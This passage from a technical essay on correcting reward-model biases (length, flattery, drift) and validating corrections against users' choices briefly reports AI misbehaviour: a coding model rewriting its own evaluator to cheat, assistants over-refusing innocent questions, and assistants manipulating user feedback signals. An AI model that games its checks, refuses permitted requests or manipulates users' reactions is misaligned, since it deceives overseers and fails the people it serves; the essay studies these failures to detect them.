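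For comparison, Huang and colleagues include a simpler method that subtracts 0.001 points per character. If scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a response 200 characters longer than another loses an extra 0.2 points, but the correction needed in the example is 0.71. A fixed penalty could also be too large for a different reward model.

### Training against flattery and jargon

Flattery and vagueness are harder to measure than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness by having a language model rewrite responses to add one feature at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers measured how often reward models disagreed with the majority, a rate they call miscalibration.

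To reduce it, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and added the new pair with the same winner. A reward model trained on such pairs learns that jargon doesn't rescue a worse response. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with very different results for each feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
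|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method overcorrects because the response with the feature is always the rejected one in the new pairs. Before the extra training, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, so there was little to correct. A developer with a calibration function could choose how many pairs to add, or give them soft labels, instead of training the reward model to treat every list as a fault.

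The extra training may have improved the reward models on sycophancy. The original models chose the sycophantic response less often than people did, and the extra training widened that difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues count this as worse because they compare the models with people's immediate judgments. If they used considered judgments instead, a model that chooses flattery less often than raters do might score better.

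As with RewardBench, the measure ignores the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. When the responses differ only in formatting, a reward model with a tiny bonus for lists and one with a huge bonus will both score the list higher, but the second would have a much larger effect on an assistant trained with it.

### Matching a total instead of individual choices

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, come closest to how forecasters correct purchase intentions. They noticed that reward models score some assistants' responses higher than people's preferences, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, would justify. Those ratings imply how often one assistant should beat another. They then looked for a single number to add to every score of the overrated assistant, so that its average predicted win rate matched the rate implied by the ratings.

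Suppose the ratings imply that an assistant should win 45% of the time, but the reward model gives it a 75% chance on every pair. The score gap has to fall from 1.10 to −0.20, a correction of −1.30. Zhu and colleagues used the corrected scores to relabel 20,000 pairs, then trained the reward model further on the new labels.

On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the most biased of the five models improved from 69.9 to 71.5 overall and from 68.7 to 73.9 on the chat section. Training it on the same pairs without the correction gave 70.0 overall, so little of the gain came from the extra data alone. The least biased model fell slightly, from 66.3 to 66.0. An assistant trained with the corrected version of the most biased model also scored 2.4 points higher on a standard test of instruction following.

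The correction works like the constants in the rail study, which make a forecast match each service's actual share. It also shares their limitation, because one number for all of an assistant's responses can't identify which of them the reward model overrates, though the model may pick up a pattern during the further training. Zhu and colleagues found that the corrected models were less sensitive to style.

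Chatbot Arena's votes are also preference labels. They can correct a reward model that has drifted from what voters like, but they won't remove any taste for length or flattery that voters share with raters. The other feature corrections, which use benchmark answers or people's immediate judgments as the standard, have the same limitation.

A developer could apply Zhu and colleagues' procedure to behaviour by replacing the Arena ratings with how often people actually choose each assistant's response. For example, if tenants see a draft from each of two assistants and send the first assistant's draft 45% of the time, the same calculation gives the offset. The calculation needs only the total for each assistant, so a developer could use it even when privacy rules prevent matching individual choices to responses.

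## Checking the corrected model

A developer checks a corrected reward model against the criterion in three steps, each of which takes more work than the last. The first step tests whether the model predicts the choices of users whose data wasn't used to build it. The second compares it with simpler alternatives, and the third uses it to train an assistant and then measures the criterion again. No published study appears to have taken all three steps with a reward model corrected to match users' choices.

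### Predicting choices outside the calibration sample

Before fitting anything, the developer should set aside some people, prompts and assistants for the test. Reusing the fitting prompts in the test can make the model look more accurate than it is, and responses from a single assistant share a style that the next assistant may not have. In the hardest test, new tenants with new disputes choose between drafts from an assistant that supplied none of the fitting data.

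Log loss is a suitable measure. Reward model training already minimises it on raters' labels, and here it is calculated on users' choices instead. A model that always predicts 50% has an average log loss of 0.693.

In the earlier example, raters preferred the more courteous draft 80% of the time and tenants sent it 65% of the time. For the longer draft, the figures were 70% and 50%. If the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the results are:

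| Model | Predicted share for the courteous draft | Predicted share for the longer draft | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80% | 70% | 0.744 |
| Every gap shrunk by one factor | 61% | 57% | 0.677 |
| Corrected for length as well | 65% | 50% | 0.670 |

The uncorrected model does worse than always predicting 50%. Shrinking every gap by the same factor gives about nine-tenths of the improvement, but in training this has the same effect as raising $\beta$. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would credit the calibration function with a gain they could have gotten by retuning the penalty.

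The last 0.007 matters more than its size suggests because it comes from the length distortion, which no setting of $\beta$ can correct. Detecting it reliably in the overall log loss would take roughly 2,400 independent choices, but about 400 choices between drafts that differ only in length would be enough to tell 57% from 50%. The developer should therefore test each suspect feature separately.

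### Why accuracy on held-out labels can't replace these checks

Reward models are usually tested on how often they agree with labels they weren't trained on, but those labels come from the same kind of raters and have the same faults. In the example, the uncorrected model agrees with raters on 70% of the length pairs, while a model that gives length no value agrees on about half. A successful correction for distortion therefore lowers measured accuracy. Correcting uniform overstatement doesn't change it.

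Accuracy can also hide serious damage to the labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied this in people, AI judges and reward models.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only the response they had picked. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and the other 182 (91%) went unnoticed.

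The sample is small, and 11 people made all 18 objections. Wu's 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% is probably too narrow because it assumes the 200 swaps are independent. An unnoticed swap also doesn't prove the person had no preference. In 69 cases the explanation matched the response they originally chose, in 42 it matched the swapped one, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. The swap came after the choice, so the original click still recorded what the person had picked. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that asking raters to explain their labels will catch errors, but it doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

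AI judges had a different weakness. When Wu correctly stated the choices of 15 models and then argued for the other response, the median model switched to it 91.4% of the time. But nine of the models almost always objected when Wu calmly told them they had chosen the response they had rejected.

Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of the 160,800 training pairs, and left the test labels unchanged. In the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% swapped, which leaves no information in the labels, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The reward margin, the average score gap in favour of the preferred response, shrank much sooner, halving with 16.3% of labels swapped in the smaller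 model and 32.6% in the larger one.

The Bradley–Terry model explains much of this difference. If a share $p$ of raters prefer A and a share $s$ of labels are swapped at random, the share of labels for A becomes

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

With $p$ at 80% and $s$ at 20%, this is 68%, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A still has the higher score, so accuracy stays the same.

Random swaps therefore act partly like a uniform understatement, which a lower $\beta$ could offset. They also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs closest to a tie, the margin nearly disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the clearest preferences left it largely intact.

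The margin can't replace accuracy as a test of a correction, however, because correcting overstatement narrows the margin on purpose.

Wu also had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then used each reward model to select the response it scored highest from increasingly large subsets. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. Selecting with the model trained on uncorrupted labels raised this score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained with half the labels swapped did no better than picking at random. Yet every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

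Those rising scores were inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of any four of them. A rise in the reward model's own score is therefore not evidence of improvement. Wu's judge was trained on raters' labels, so if raters overvalue length, it probably does too. The experiment shows that selection stopped improving by that judge's standard. It didn't involve users or train an assistant.

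### Training with both models

The training runs being compared should differ only in the reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which four training runs shared the same prompts, starting model and settings. The evaluators were independent of the reward models used in training.

A developer testing a correction needs three runs:

1. The uncorrected reward model with the usual $\beta$.
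2. The uncorrected reward model with the $\beta$ that works best.
3. The corrected reward model with the $\beta$ that works best for it.

"Best" means best on the criterion in a small validation sample. Both reward models should get the same number of attempts. The difference between the second and third runs is the benefit of the correction.

The scale of the scores can distort this comparison. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses an assistant is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$. A correction that shrinks every gap between scores to 0.29 of its size leaves only about 8% of the variance, so the corrected run could look like a failure only because the developer stopped it too soon.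 Developers also commonly rescale rewards to a standard size before training, which would undo a uniform correction. The developer should check for such rescaling and compare the assistants when they have moved about equally far from the reference model.

Razin and colleagues also prove that training with the same reward model can improve one language model quickly and another slowly. The runs should therefore use the language model the developer plans to release.

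Selection is a first test that takes less compute than training. Each reward model picks the best of, say, 16 drafts, and tenants compare the picks whenever they differ. Scaling all rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change which draft scores highest, so this test doesn't need a separate run with a retuned penalty. But selection searches far fewer responses than training does, so a correction that passes may still fail in training.

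After training, the developer measures the criterion again with new users. If tenants choose between drafts from two assistants, about 800 choices are enough to reliably distinguish a 55% share from 50%. If the criterion is whether tenants get their deposits back, each tenant can send only one draft, and detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share who succeed takes about 1,500 tenants per assistant. Immediate ratings would be easier to collect, but in the simulated shop in *RLHS*, they rose during training while customers did worse.

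*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* comes closest to a complete check, although it trained a reward model on users' "love" reactions instead of correcting raters' labels. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live reaction rate. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8. The researchers then trained new versions on these scores and randomly assigned users to them. The reaction rate rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the scores and by 28% with a larger one.

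The reward model predicted users' behaviour, and training on it changed that behaviour in the expected direction. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, so developers should measure at least one outcome besides the criterion.

### How asking for labels changes the choices

Clicking draft A may make a tenant more likely to send it later. Labels would then look more predictive in the calibration sample than they are for the many users who never label anything.

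Market researchers call this self-generated validity. *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz, 2005) used data from surveyed consumers to estimate the pre-survey intentions of both this group and similar consumers who were not surveyed, then compared these latent intentions with what each group bought. Across three field studies, the correlation between latent intentions and purchases was on average 58% stronger among surveyed consumers. For example, a correlation of 0.30 without a survey would be about 0.47 with one.

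Asking people whether they will do something can also change how many of them do it, which psychologists call the question–behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, combined 116 tests and found that asking increased the behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations on average. This fell to 0.15 after they adjusted for studies that were probably missing from the literature. The effect was 0.34 for consumer behaviour. It was larger when people predicted their behaviour (0.29) than when they stated an intention (0.12), which is a possible drawback of asking raters for chances.

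Later evidence suggests that the average effect may be smaller still, at least for health. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found an effect of 0.06 across 43 randomised comparisons. The six preregistered studies, which had about 59,000 participants, found no effect (−0.02).

A small effect on the total doesn't rule out self-generated validity. Suppose half the pairs are ones where labels favour A by 80 to 20, and the other half favour B by the same amount. The developer randomly decides which tenants label the drafts before choosing one to send:

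| | Send A when labels favour A | Send A when labels favour B | Send A overall | Implied $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants who label first | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.61 |
| Tenants who never label | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.29 |

The labels predict choices much better in the first group, so a calibration function fitted on that group would leave every score gap about twice as large as it should be for ordinary users. Comparing the totals would miss this effect of labelling, because both groups send A half the time.

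The unasked group gave no labels, so the developer needs the same outside prediction for both groups, such as paid raters' labels on the same pairs. About 350 choices per group would reliably distinguish 70% from 60%. If the groups differ, the developer should fit $k$ and the feature corrections on the tenants who never labelled.

French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, recommend ways to limit this problem in health trials, such as taking outcomes from routine records where possible and using identical measurements in every group. When the concern is serious, they describe using the Solomon four-group design, which randomises both the treatment and the initial measurement. Here, a random half of each assistant's users would label responses first. If the corrected assistant does better only among people who labelled, its advantage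 won't carry over to ordinary users.

When the criterion is itself a later rating, the developer has to ask the comparison group for that rating, but should ask only for that one, after the outcome is known.

### When the assistant changes

A correction fitted on an old assistant can fail on a new one even if users and prompts stay the same. For example, if the new assistant's long drafts contained useful detail where the old one repeated itself, the old length penalty would be too large.

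*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) indicates how quickly reward models can become outdated. It repeatedly updated a chat model in production and tested older reward models on later batches of preferences. Their accuracy was about 55–60% for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, where 50% is chance. Accuracy on a new batch improved once the training data included that batch. The labels and tasks may have changed along with the assistant, so the new responses may not account for all of the decline.

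*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also found that reward models trained on labels from weaker models could do well on data similar to their training data but fail on other preference datasets. A good result on the original calibration sample is therefore weak evidence that the corrected model will do well on other data.

The assistant also changes during a single training run. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by periodically retraining the reward model, giving more weight to old responses that the current assistant is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat, but reweighting can't add information about kinds of responses missing from the old data.

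The most direct warning sign is the average residual, meaning the actual outcome minus the predicted one, on responses from the new assistant. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend measuring it on 50 to 200 cases for each new model. They calibrated a cheap AI judge against a more expensive one, GPT-5, using responses from one model. The calibration carried over to three other models but failed on one they had instructed to be unhelpful, whose average GPT-5 score was 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. Because GPT-5's scores served as the actual outcomes, the study tests the procedure but doesn't show that either judge matches people.

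Their sample sizes are also small for yes-or-no choices. With 50 choices, a developer can reliably detect only errors of about 20 percentage points or more, and with 200, only errors of about 10 points or more. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest checking the residual in each tenth of the score range, because opposite errors can cancel out. For preference labels, the developer should check it by feature as well.

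### When training exploits what the correction left out

Once a correction removes the reward for length, training may reinforce another feature that raters overvalue. For instance, drafts of messages to landlords might start citing laws with more confidence than the facts justify. The sign of this problem is that the reward keeps rising while users' choices don't improve.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that assistants trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a separate one penalised them. A second reward model is useful for detecting such faults, but if both models learned from similar raters, they may miss the same ones.

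*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and inspecting responses that get unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. The developer can use these responses to work out which feature to add to the calibration function.

These checks need to continue throughout training. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a coding model that tried to cheat by rewriting its own evaluator and failed. It went back to solving the tasks, so a check in the middle of training would have found nothing wrong, but it returned to cheating when that earned more reward than further improvement.

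### When the assistant shapes the criterion

An assistant can also change the behaviour that the developer uses as evidence, as the chatbot did when it attracted "love" reactions by saying goodbye. An email assistant might end every draft with "This is ready to send", which could lead users to accept more drafts without making the drafts any better.

The developer can check whether the criterion improves while task success or considered judgments don't. The developer can also keep a random group of users on the old assistant for several months, then show both groups the same pairs of responses. If the groups choose differently, experience with the new assistant has changed what users prefer. They may have learned to recognise better responses, or they may have become used to the new assistant's style. Considered judgments can help to tell which.

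Refitting makes this failure worse, because a fresh calibration sample would record the new behaviour as a preference and the next assistant would learn to encourage it further. *Controllable AI* cites work that gives older preference data less weight when preferences drift. Doing so is sensible when people's needs have changed, but risky when the assistant caused the change.

### When to discard the correction

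The developer should set the limits before seeing any results. The default should be the uncorrected reward model with a retuned penalty, and these rules decide when to return to it:

1. If the feature corrections don't predict the choices of new, unasked users better than a single factor does, remove them and adjust only $\beta$.
2. If the assistant trained on corrected scores doesn't beat the default on the criterion, or does worse on safety, discard the correction.
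3. If the average residual on a new assistant exceeds the limit, stop using the correction and refit it. If the refitted version fails on the next assistant too, discard it, because the errors are changing faster than the developer can measure them.
4. If the assistant has learned to influence the criterion, discard the correction and choose another criterion before fitting a new one.

A limit of five percentage points would be reasonable for the third rule, and checking it takes about 800 choices. If the correction fails on only one kind of prompt, the developer can drop it for just those prompts. An inconclusive result under the first two rules should count against the correction, because the default takes less work to maintain and has fewer parts that can go out of date.
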